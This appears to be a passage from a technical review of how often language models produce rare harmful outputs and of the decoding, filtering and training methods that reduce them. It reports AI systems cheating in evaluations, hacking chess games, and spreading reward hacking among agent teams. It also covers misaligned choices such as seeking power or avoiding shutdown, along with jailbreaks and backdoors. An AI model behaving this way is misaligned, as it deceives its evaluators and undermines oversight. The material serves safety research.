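Some experimenters have repeated a single task often enough to estimate how likely a harmful output is on that task. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports 20 games of chess that GPT-6 Astra played against a strong program. The instructions described the games as an evaluation of the model's ability, but it secretly used a chess engine in all 20. This result puts the probability of that behavior above about 0.86 with 95 percent confidence, so for this prompt it was firmly in the high-probability center. The same model never exceeded its authorized target in OpenAI's test.

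Hoang then replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", and the model used the engine in 1 of 10 games. Three other versions, which linked to a short definition of ability, gave 0 out of 10. Hoang had picked these wordings from 41 candidates after three trials of each, but the counts come from fresh runs, so luck in the selection can't explain them.

Hoang argues that the original result may not have been cheating, because tools could reasonably count as part of a model's ability if it was trained to use them. On this view, the new wording changed which actions were allowed as well as how likely they were. In a comment on the article, Brendan Long objects that users need to know in advance that a model will do what they meant, and can't try 41 wordings first. Long's objection matters more for safety, but Hoang's point affects the measurement. If a judge accepted the engine as a legitimate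 tool, the measured cheating rate would fall from 100 percent to zero with no change in the model.

The probability of a harmful output on a given task isn't always near 0 or 1. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts a chess experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of runs and the older o1-preview tried to in 36 percent of 123 runs. If all 123 runs used the same prompt, o1-preview's probability of trying to hack the game was between about 0.28 and 0.44. That would make cheating less likely than honest play, but far too common to count as a tail event.

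An agent's input also includes what has already happened in its task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents working in teams. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

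The effect carried over to new problems with an empty team record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on these problems, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These percentages are again averages, but the comparisons show how one rare cheat can make further cheating common. A harmful answer follows a similar pattern, with an unlikely opening and a likely continuation. If 20 agents work one after another and each has a 2 percent chance of cheating unprompted, at least one agent will cheat in about a third of teams. Cheating may then be the most likely choice for every later agent that sees it.

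### Rare prompts with near-certain harm

Harm can be rare overall and still almost certain for particular prompts. The overall probability of a harmful answer combines how often each prompt arrives with the prompt's own harmful mass:

overall probability of harm = Σ P(prompt) × harmful mass of that prompt

Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully on every prompt. A second model always answers harmfully on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Both produce one harmful answer per million queries on average, but the first model's harmful answers are in the low-probability tail of its outputs. The second model gives harmful answers only to rare prompts, but for those prompts they are in the high-probability center of its outputs.

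A tester who draws 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 random prompts has a 63 percent chance of finding a harmful answer with the first model, but only a 0.1 percent chance with the second. Stricter truncation could remove the first model's harmful answers but would not remove the second's. Anyone who found the second model's bad prompt could also use it repeatedly.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the second kind of case. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input. The task is to estimate how often random inputs produce a chosen target token when the true probability is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

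The experiments used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. Running each model on about 4 billion inputs gave reliable reference probabilities. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost never find a target token.

One family of methods is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues used it to reweight answers, and Wu and Hilton use it to reweight inputs. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that favors those with a high score for the target token:

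q(input) ∝ p(input) × exp(target token's score / T)

Here p is the original input distribution, and T controls how strongly q favors high scores. One version samples from q with a random walk that changes one input token at a time. A simpler version adjusts each input position separately.

The other family, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the target token. It doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. The better of two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 recorded activations into about 4 billion artificial ones.

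Importance sampling won. The simpler version did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The better extrapolation method came next, and a cruder one that fits a bell curve to the score differences barely improved on a constant guess. The scoring rule depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

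loss = r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other target tokens. Someone estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would have no such probabilities to fit a curve to, so the accuracy of the uncorrected estimates matters more.

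Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, the method that performed worse, because of how developers could use it in training. A developer who can estimate how often a model does something undesirable can train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that trigger the behavior and training on them. This is essentially adversarial training, which is therefore a special case of minimizing an estimated probability. Activation extrapolation produces an estimate without such inputs, so training a model to lower that estimate would be a different kind of training.

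The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example where a search fails, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A similar difficulty could arise with a model that behaves well in training but harmfully when it detects signs of deployment. ARC's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, proposes testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least some probability. The harmful response might be nearly certain once such a sign appears, even if no ordinary test contains one.

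This is still a long way off. The experiments cover only single tokens, and Wu and Hilton point out that the worrying behaviors involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) let both the prompt and the answer vary. For each prompt, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behavior. If the behavior is a harmful answer, this probability is the prompt's harmful mass. They use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set from the same source.

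Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Using results from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the small set. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 1 in a million and one in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach about 0.002 and one in 100,000 about 0.017.

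In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested these prompts on two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is smaller than the total probability of all harmful outputs.

When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least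 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring the total probability of harmful answers. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term that useful instructions would contain. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, but only by a factor of about 1.5, so many of the highest probabilities must have been large. Harmful answers were therefore common for the worst prompts in these sets, even though the researchers had selected substances for which no prompt in a sample of 100 had a harmful-answer probability as high as 0.5.

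The same method worked for prompts that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. With two options, a probability above 0.5 makes the misaligned action the most likely answer. They used sets of system prompts in which none pushed the probability above 0.5 to forecast how often prompts in general would. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with about four for the log-normal method.

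A large service can also have a high overall risk of producing harmful output even when no single prompt is likely to elicit it, as Jones and colleagues found.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model violate this assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for the model may too. The largest test sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, while a popular service handles billions of queries.

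### Where the tail picture holds

For most prompts that plainly ask for something the model recognizes as harmful and has learned to refuse, harmful answers lie in the tail. But Angell and colleagues found that a paraphrase can be enough to make harmful answers fairly likely. The more prompts a model receives, the more likely it is that at least one has a harmful answer near the center.

Many confident errors are high-probability outputs. Bias involves differences between likely answers, so treating harm as a low-probability tail explains little about it. For agents, whether harmful behavior is likely depends on the model and the task. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats across Gray Swan's scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more often than not. Further training can also make harmful outputs more likely, as it did in the models that learned misbehavior from insecure code.

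In all these cases, a harmful answer becomes improbable when training has made some other response much more likely, whether that is a refusal, an admission of ignorance or an honest report that a task can't be done. Where no such response has a clear advantage, the model can give a harmful answer under both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding.

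## Safety methods that cut unlikely outputs during generation

When refusals hold nearly all the probability, software that never picks an unlikely output will never pick a harmful one. Tail-selective methods rely on this by treating low probability as a warning sign. They change how the software chooses tokens or answers but leave the model's weights unchanged. Some use only the model's own probabilities, while others compare them with those of a more trusted model.

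### Cooling and truncation

Lowering the temperature requires only the next-token probabilities. It doesn't remove any tokens outright and, as explained earlier, helps only if refusals were already the more likely response. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the expected pattern for two models trained to decide on safety before they reason: attacks succeeded more often as temperature, top-p or top-k rose. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one set of jailbreak prompts the success rate rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

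Users who want varied text may not accept a low temperature for every answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses greedy decoding only for refusals. The software starts a greedy answer and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. If the answer matches one, the software finishes and returns it. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples at the usual high temperature.

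Across seven models at a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9 percent of greedy decoding's refusals, and the gate preserved 98.3 percent. The gain was larger over repeated tries. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten ordinary samples, compared with 1.5 to 11.9 percent with the gate. The gate also preserves needless refusals, and it adds no protection when the greedy answer already complies, as it mostly did for the financial misconduct prompts described earlier.

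Unlike lowering the temperature, top-p truncation can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. With p set to 0.95, it drops a token only if more likely tokens already add up to 0.95, so it never drops one with a probability above 0.05. In the earlier example, where the compliant token has a probability of 0.001, truncation leaves only the refusal.

Suppose instead that the compliant token has probability 0.2, the main refusing token has 0.75, and five other refusing tokens have 0.01 each. The two most likely tokens reach 0.95, so top-p drops the other five. Rescaling raises the compliant token's probability from 0.20 to 0.21. A lower threshold can produce a larger increase. If the main refusing token has 0.35 and 45 others have 0.01 each, top-p at 0.5 raises the compliant token's probability from 0.20 to 0.36. At each step, a surviving token's probability can grow by a factor of at most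 1/p.

Top-k selects tokens by rank, so with k at 50 it keeps a token with probability 0.001 unless at least 50 tokens are likelier. This is why searches find more harmful answers under top-k than under top-p. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but that top-p's result depends on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the cut. For example, a compliant token might have probability 0.01 and a refusing one 0.99. With a temperature of 2 and top-p at 0.95, cutting first removes the compliant token, but applying the temperature first raises its probability to 0.09, so it survives the cut.

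Both methods are counterproductive once a model has started to comply with a harmful request, because the harmful continuation is then likely and the unlikely tokens include the ones that would break it off. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of switching to a refusal at every token. Under plain sampling, only 1.7 percent of harmful answers would still be harmful after 100 tokens. If the harmful tokens together have the other 96 percent, top-p at 0.95 can remove every token that starts a refusal, in which case all of the answers stay harmful. If there is only one harmful token and one refusal token at each step, a temperature of 0.5 would leave 84 percent of the answers harmful. Many aligned models rarely break off a harmful answer, so the methods make less difference to them, but truncation still doesn't protect them once the answer has begun.

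### What else is in the tail

Truncation also removes good text. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation would exclude the writer's next token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. On average across five open models, top-k excluded 18.1 percent of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and 8.1 percent at k = 50. Top-p excluded 8.0 percent at p = 0.9 and 3.9 percent at p = 0.95.

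With 3.9 percent of tokens excluded, top-p at 0.95 could generate only about 2 percent of 100-token human passages if the exclusions were independent. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, so the true share may differ.

A probability floor, which keeps every token above a fixed probability, preserves more of the writers' choices than top-p does. In a separate comparison, a floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.2 percent of their tokens and top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.8 percent, although both kept about 90 tokens per step on average. But the floor is less safe when a compliant opening has a probability of 0.001 and one refusing token has the rest, because the floor keeps the compliant opening and top-p at 0.9 removes it.

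Rare correct answers can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model starts a hard problem with the wrong step 96 percent of the time and the right one 4 percent of the time. A hundred samples without top-p would have a 98 percent chance of including the right step at least once, and a program that checks solutions could then find it. Top-p at 0.95 would remove the right step from every sample, so drawing more samples would not help.

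### Who controls the settings

Cooling and truncation protect only against users who can't change these settings, and some providers now restrict them. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, users of this Anthropic model must leave the temperature at 1 or unset, can set top-p only to 0.99 or higher, and can't use top-k. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models. It also rejects prefilled openings, which Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* had recommended for earlier models as a "powerful technique".

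OpenAI's reasoning models have similar limits. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's user forum, a developer posted an error message stating that the model supports only a temperature of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, describes this as the general rule for reasoning models, with exceptions such as GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off.

Fixing the temperature at 1 stops users from raising it, but also stops cautious customers from lowering it. At that setting, an opening that complies with a harmful request keeps its original probability, so repeated sampling can still produce it. Blocking prefilled openings probably improves safety more, because prefilling lets users skip the unlikely part of a harmful answer. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still raise the temperature and prefill openings.

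### Filters on finished answers

A likelihood filter computes the length-normalized probability of a complete answer and discards the answer if that probability is below a threshold. This guarantees only that every delivered answer meets the threshold.

In the invented example from the start, the 50-token harmful answer scored 0.70, so it would pass a threshold of 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 would block it but pass the 500-token version with the same rare opening, which scored 0.79. The stricter threshold would also block a lot of harmless text, because a long sampled answer scores close to 1 divided by the branching factor. Ordinary prose with a branching factor of 2 scores about 0.5.

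It makes more sense to compare the answer's probability with that under another model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this to keep a specialized chatbot on topic. Their method, VALID, uses a small guide model trained only on text from the chatbot's subject. It accepts an answer of N tokens if:

log₂ [P(answer, given the prompt) / G(answer)] ≤ k × N

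P is the chatbot's probability, G is the guide's, and k sets the strictness. If VALID rejects T answers in a row, it abstains. An answer can pass only if its probability on each draw is at most 2^(kN) × G(answer), and there are at most T draws. So for every prompt:

P(VALID gives this answer) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(answer)

The guide model doesn't receive the prompt, so no attack on the prompt can raise this bound. With k = 1, each additional token doubles the factor 2^(kN) but lowers G(answer), so the bound tightens with length only if the guide gives the answer's tokens a geometric mean probability below 0.5.

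When k was set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic texts, 95 percent of the off-topic test texts had an upper bound below 1 in 10 billion on their probability of being generated. But each bound covers only one exact text. If there are billions of off-topic texts, their total probability could still be large, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge they can't compute a useful bound on that total.

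The method also rejects some correct answers. Without the filter, a medical model correctly answered 73.4 percent of the questions in the PubMedQA benchmark. Emde and colleagues then counted a question only if VALID also accepted the correct written answer. The score fell to 66.7 percent when they required a bound of 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic test text, and to 47.7 percent at 1 in 10 billion, a loss of about a third of the correct answers.

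VALID is also poor at identifying harm within its subject. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. The guide would accept that answer even in reply to a question about how often to shower.

### Capping the ratio to a trusted model

A ratio cap combines a capable but untrusted model with a trusted one. At every token, it limits each possible next token's probability to α times the probability the trusted model gives it, and redistributes any excess among tokens that are still below their limits. If the trusted model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and α is 2, the combined system can give it at most 0.002.

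The guarantee for whole answers follows by multiplication. Let pᵢ be the trusted model's probability for the i-th token, qᵢ the combined system's, and αᵢ the cap. For an answer of n tokens:

q₁ × … × qₙ ≤ (α₁ × … × αₙ) × (p₁ × … × pₙ)

If the product of the caps never exceeds some number A on any path, adding up the answers in any set gives:

probability under the combined system ≤ A × probability under the trusted model

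The set can contain all harmful answers, and nobody has to list them or define harm in advance. The weakness is that A grows quickly. The table assumes the same cap at every token. Its last column gives the output length at which the bound reaches 1, and so rules nothing out, when harmful answers have a total probability of 0.001 under the trusted model.

| Cap per token | Largest increase over 100 tokens | Bound becomes useless at |
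|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10 tokens |
| 1.1 | about 14,000 | 73 tokens |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 695 tokens |

Limiting the increase to a factor of 10 over 300 tokens would require a constant cap of about 1.008 per token, which leaves the capable model almost no influence. A better method is to limit only the total increase, allow larger increases on the tokens where the capable model helps most, and switch to the trusted model when the total reaches the limit.

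The actual risk can be far below the bound. If the trusted model starts to comply with probability 0.001 and the two models behave identically afterward, a cap of 2 keeps the probability of harmful output at or below 0.002, however long the output is. The bound is higher because it also covers an untrusted model that raises the probability of harm at every token. But the cap does little after a compliant opening if the trusted model would also continue harmfully, as many aligned models would.

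Researchers developed this kind of guarantee for copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a second model trained without access to a protected work. The second model should have only a minute chance of reproducing a long passage from that work. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to each token. They consider only distributions whose KL divergence from the trusted model's distribution is within a budget, and choose the one closest to the capable model's. The divergences add up over the answer, so the budgets for each token also limit the total divergence.

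Unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like text that the capable model has memorized, the method starts with a debt, so the trusted model writes more of the opening. He and colleagues had found that copying tends to start early in the output.

Combining Llama 3.1 70B with a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the two models. The combination scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.09 for the small model alone, and ran about 10 percent slower than the large model.

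The same budgets would be much less effective against harmful answers. Moving all the probability onto an event that has probability s under the trusted model requires log(1/s) nats of divergence. That is 230 nats for a passage with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but 6.9 for harmful answers with a total probability of 0.001. The smallest budget He and colleagues tested was 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, or 20 in total. If that budget is in nats, it would limit the passage to a probability of about 9 percent and put no limit on the harmful answers.

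Even for copyright, a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable verbatim copying, as *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves.

### Requiring several models to agree

With consensus sampling, nobody needs to know which model to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models and assume that at least s of them are safe. The software picks a model at random, draws a complete answer from it and computes the probability of that exact answer under every model. It then accepts the answer with probability:

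(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

The method abstains if it rejects R answers in a row. An answer that has a high probability under only one model is therefore unlikely to be returned.

The proof is short. In any round, the chance of drawing a given answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest. Added up over all harmful answers, this can't exceed the average harmful mass of the s safest models. With at most R rounds:

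harmful mass ≤ R × average harmful mass of the s safest models

Unlike the product of ratio caps, this bound doesn't loosen with length, but length does affect how often the system abstains. Suppose two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, where overlap is the sum over all answers of the lower of the two probabilities. Each round then succeeds with probability at least 0.1. Getting the abstention rate below 1 percent could take 44 rounds, which allows up to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may be exponentially small for long free-form answers.

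One test of consensus sampling used an image model, 30 prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

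Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model, than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, but one jailbreak often works on many. When it does, all the models assign the harmful answers high probability, so the method has no disagreement to detect. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstentions by returning one of the rejected answers with probability 1/2 after the last round.

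### Filtering by predicted harm

The alternative is to ignore how likely a token is and predict whether it will lead to a safe answer. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier on a model's internal activations to estimate V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe given the text so far. The software draws several candidates for each token and takes the first whose V is at least a threshold c, or the one with the highest V if none qualifies.

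If its classifier is accurate, this filter removes a compliant opening that leads to harm, whether the opening's probability is 0.001 or 0.6, and keeps a correct step even when it is rare. It also favors tokens that turn away from a harmful answer instead of cutting them. If each candidate token has a 4 percent chance of turning away, ten candidates include at least one that does about a third of the time, so few harmful answers would continue for long.

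If V were exact and some token always qualified, every answer would be safe with probability at least c. Einbinder and colleagues also derive a limit on false alarms, meaning answers that would have been safe but that the filter changes anyway. Among answers that end up safe, the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, vary from token to token but don't drift upward on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that they ever rise far above their starting value. If p is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely:

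false-alarm rate ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.99, the limit is 1 percent when c = 0.5 and 9 percent when c = 0.9. For p = 0.85 and c = 0.9, the formula gives 159 percent, so it sets no limit.

Because the classifier only estimates V, Einbinder and colleagues choose c by testing values on held-out safe answers until the false-alarm rate meets a target. The table compares their filter with controlled decoding, which makes tokens with a higher V more likely but doesn't exclude any.

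| Test set | Harmless, no filter | Harmless, controlled decoding | Harmless, value filter | Target false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter cut harmful answers by about half to three quarters, but at these settings it could change 45 to 85 percent of the answers that were already safe. Many of the changes may be small. Across the settings tested, the filtered answers stayed closer to the original model's than rival methods' answers did, and they were about as helpful as those answers at a given level of safety.

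The same Llama model labeled the classifier's training data and graded the results, so the filter may partly have learned to match that model's labels. Even so, the Llama model graded 6.5 to 7.5 percent of the filtered answers as harmful.

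## Training against rare harmful outputs

Decoding rules and filters block harmful answers but don't change the probability the model assigns them. Training can lower that probability. The usual method is reward training, which works well on common faults and poorly on rare ones.

### Why rewards stop reaching the tail

In reward training, the model learns from answers it happens to write. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the weights by:

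update ∝ average of (r(x) − b) × ∇log p(x)

The average is over answers x sampled from the model, and r(x) is the reward for x. The baseline b is often the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and ∇log p(x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of x fastest. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers a bad answer's probability only when the model samples that answer.

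Suppose a training run draws 16 answers to a prompt that the model answers harmfully 1 time in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 16 is harmful is 0.16 percent. If all 16 are refusals with the same reward, each reward equals the baseline and the update is zero.

Larger samples don't solve the problem, because training slows as harmful outputs become rarer. Suppose a model decides only whether to comply with a harmful request, and a single score determines its probability of complying, p. Each training step changes the score by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p), because harmful samples become rarer as p falls. A given change in the score then changes p by an amount also proportional to p(1 − p). When p is small, each step therefore lowers it by an amount proportional to p². If going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes 900 steps, the next tenfold reduction takes 9,000 and the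 one after that 90,000. At the KL-penalty optimum, each tenfold reduction requires only a fixed extra reward, but a real run stops long before it reaches that optimum.

Updates on other answers can also indirectly raise or lower the probability of rare answers. In Goodfire's experiment, a stage of reinforcement learning made a previously unseen kind of compliance appear about once in 100 answers.

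### A second model that looks for bad answers

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, RePULSe, adds a second model whose job is to write the bad answers that the first one hardly ever produces. It starts from a target distribution that favors low rewards:

target(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−s × r(x))

Here p(x) is the current model's probability for the answer, and s controls how strongly the target favors bad answers. If refusals earn a reward of 5 and harmful answers −5, then with s = 1, harmful answers that total 1 in 10,000 of the model's probability make up 69 percent of the target's. Because the formula includes p(x), the target concentrates on the bad answers the model is most likely to give, and it changes as the model learns.

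Nobody can sample from this target directly, so RePULSe trains the second model, q, to approximate it. The training minimizes the KL divergence D(target‖q), which becomes large if q gives too little probability to any kind of answer that is likely under the target. This pushes q to cover many kinds of bad answer, including ones that a narrower search would miss. Because q is only an approximation, RePULSe corrects its samples by importance sampling, with weights proportional to target(x) / q(x) and scaled to add up to 1.

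The loss then has two parts:

loss = −(average reward of the model's own answers) + α × (weighted average of log p(x) over q's answers)

The first part is ordinary reward training. The second, weighted by α, lowers the probability of the bad answers. It acts on log p(x), so its effect doesn't weaken as an answer becomes rare. Zhao and colleagues avoided an alternative called the unlikelihood penalty because it has only a weak effect on tokens that are already improbable.

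They also tried applying ordinary reward training to the bad answers, with the average reward of those answers as the baseline. This failed because it raised the probability of every bad answer that scored above the baseline, so the model soon learned to write text that was bad but not the worst.

A toy experiment shows the plateau that the calculation predicts. The small model DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the completions were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly. Ordinary reward training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

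They then trained two chat models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 20,000 prompts that mixed ordinary requests with attacks. Every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe, which uses half of its samples on q, made half as many updates to the model itself. They plotted the share of answers with very low rewards against the average return, which is the reward minus a KL penalty. In this experiment, the settings that produced the fewest bad answers had somewhat lower returns. RePULSe lost less return than the other methods at low rates of bad answers for SmolLM, and had a better trade-off more generally for Llama. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, though that test used only ten prompts.

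The evidence does not yet cover the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the method, because each trained Llama model gave only 10,000 test answers, too few to measure rates far below 1 in 10,000. Answers counted as bad if they scored low on the same reward model that guided the training, so a harmful answer that scored high would count as good. The result also depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, which make training slower to settle, the ordinary methods did far better with four passes over the prompts than RePULSe did with two.

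Zhao and colleagues also expect difficulty with better-trained models, because q gets little signal to learn from if bad answers are rare from the start. The method may therefore work least well in the cases where developers need it most. Wu and Hilton's idea of training against an estimated probability is meant to address this difficulty, since it doesn't require finding examples first. Because q is trained to misbehave, a capable q could also do harm if someone stole it.

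### Retraining on varied harmful answers

A simpler approach is to collect harmful answers first and then train against them. Hajra and colleagues drew 64 answers per request with each of three sampling methods, then used the harmful ones as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. They trained a separate copy of the model on each method's examples and tested every copy with 64 plain samples per request.

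| Source of the harmful examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Plain sampling | 36% |
| Their own sampler | 24% |

Diverse beam search builds several answers in parallel and penalizes overlap between them, but it tends to vary the wording more than the content. Hajra and colleagues' sampler, which discards unfinished answers that resemble others, finds more distinct kinds of harm. Hajra and colleagues credit this variety for the better result. Their sampler also usually finds harmful answers to more requests, so part of the advantage may come from having more examples. If the test used 100 requests, like their other tests, the gap between 24 and 36 percent is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

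The paper's abstract reports 33 and 41 percent "greater reductions" in the attack success rate, but those percentages compare the final rates. The best method's final rate of 24 percent was 33 percent lower than plain sampling's 36 percent and 41 percent lower than diverse beam search's 41 percent. The best method reduced the rate by 51 percentage points, compared with 39 for plain sampling and 34 for diverse beam search, so its reduction was 31 percent and 50 percent greater, respectively.

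A test with 64 answers per request mostly detects harm that is moderately rare. If every request had the same harmful mass, the drop from 75 to 24 percent would mean that the chance of harm per answer fell from about 2.1 to 0.4 percent. A request with a harmful mass of 1 in 1,000 has only a 6 percent chance of counting as a success. The experiment therefore shows that training can make uncommon harm several times rarer, but not what happened to harm that was already rarer than 1 in 1,000.

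### Giving the worst answers more weight

A model can have a high average reward even if a few of its answers are disastrous. Suppose that 90 percent of its answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1, 9 percent earn 0, and 1 percent earn −10. The average is 0.8. An alternative objective, the conditional value at risk, averages the reward over only a chosen fraction of the answers, starting from the worst. It is −1 for the worst 10 percent and −10 for the worst 1 percent.

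Training can use an equivalent form:

conditional value at risk = maximum over c of [c − (1/a) × average of max(c − r, 0)]

The best c is the reward that separates the worst fraction a of answers from the rest. Answers above this cut-off have no influence on training, and answers below it count 1/a times as much as usual. With a at 10 percent, a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 samples counts as if it appeared once in 1,000. Giving it much influence would require an a close to 1 in 10,000, and training would then discard nearly every sample. The objective changes how much a rare answer counts once the model has written it, but doesn't help find such answers.

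*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, trained for different values of a. The table shows average scores on the worst 20 and worst 80 percent of answers. Higher is better in every row, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Worst 20%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 20%, trained on worst 90% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 90% |
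|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst 10 percent improved the worst results in all three tasks. In the film review task, the score across most answers seems to have dropped, as expected, but the difference of 0.10 is small next to a standard deviation of about 0.25 over five training runs. In the harmfulness task there was no such drop, since the model trained on the worst 10 percent also did better on the worst 80 percent.

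This may be because harmful answers were already common before training, so improving the tail meant improving the model's answers overall. The model initially scored −2.83 on the worst 20 percent of its answers and −2.38 on the worst 80 percent. It started out very different from a well-aligned model that refuses 999 times in 1,000.

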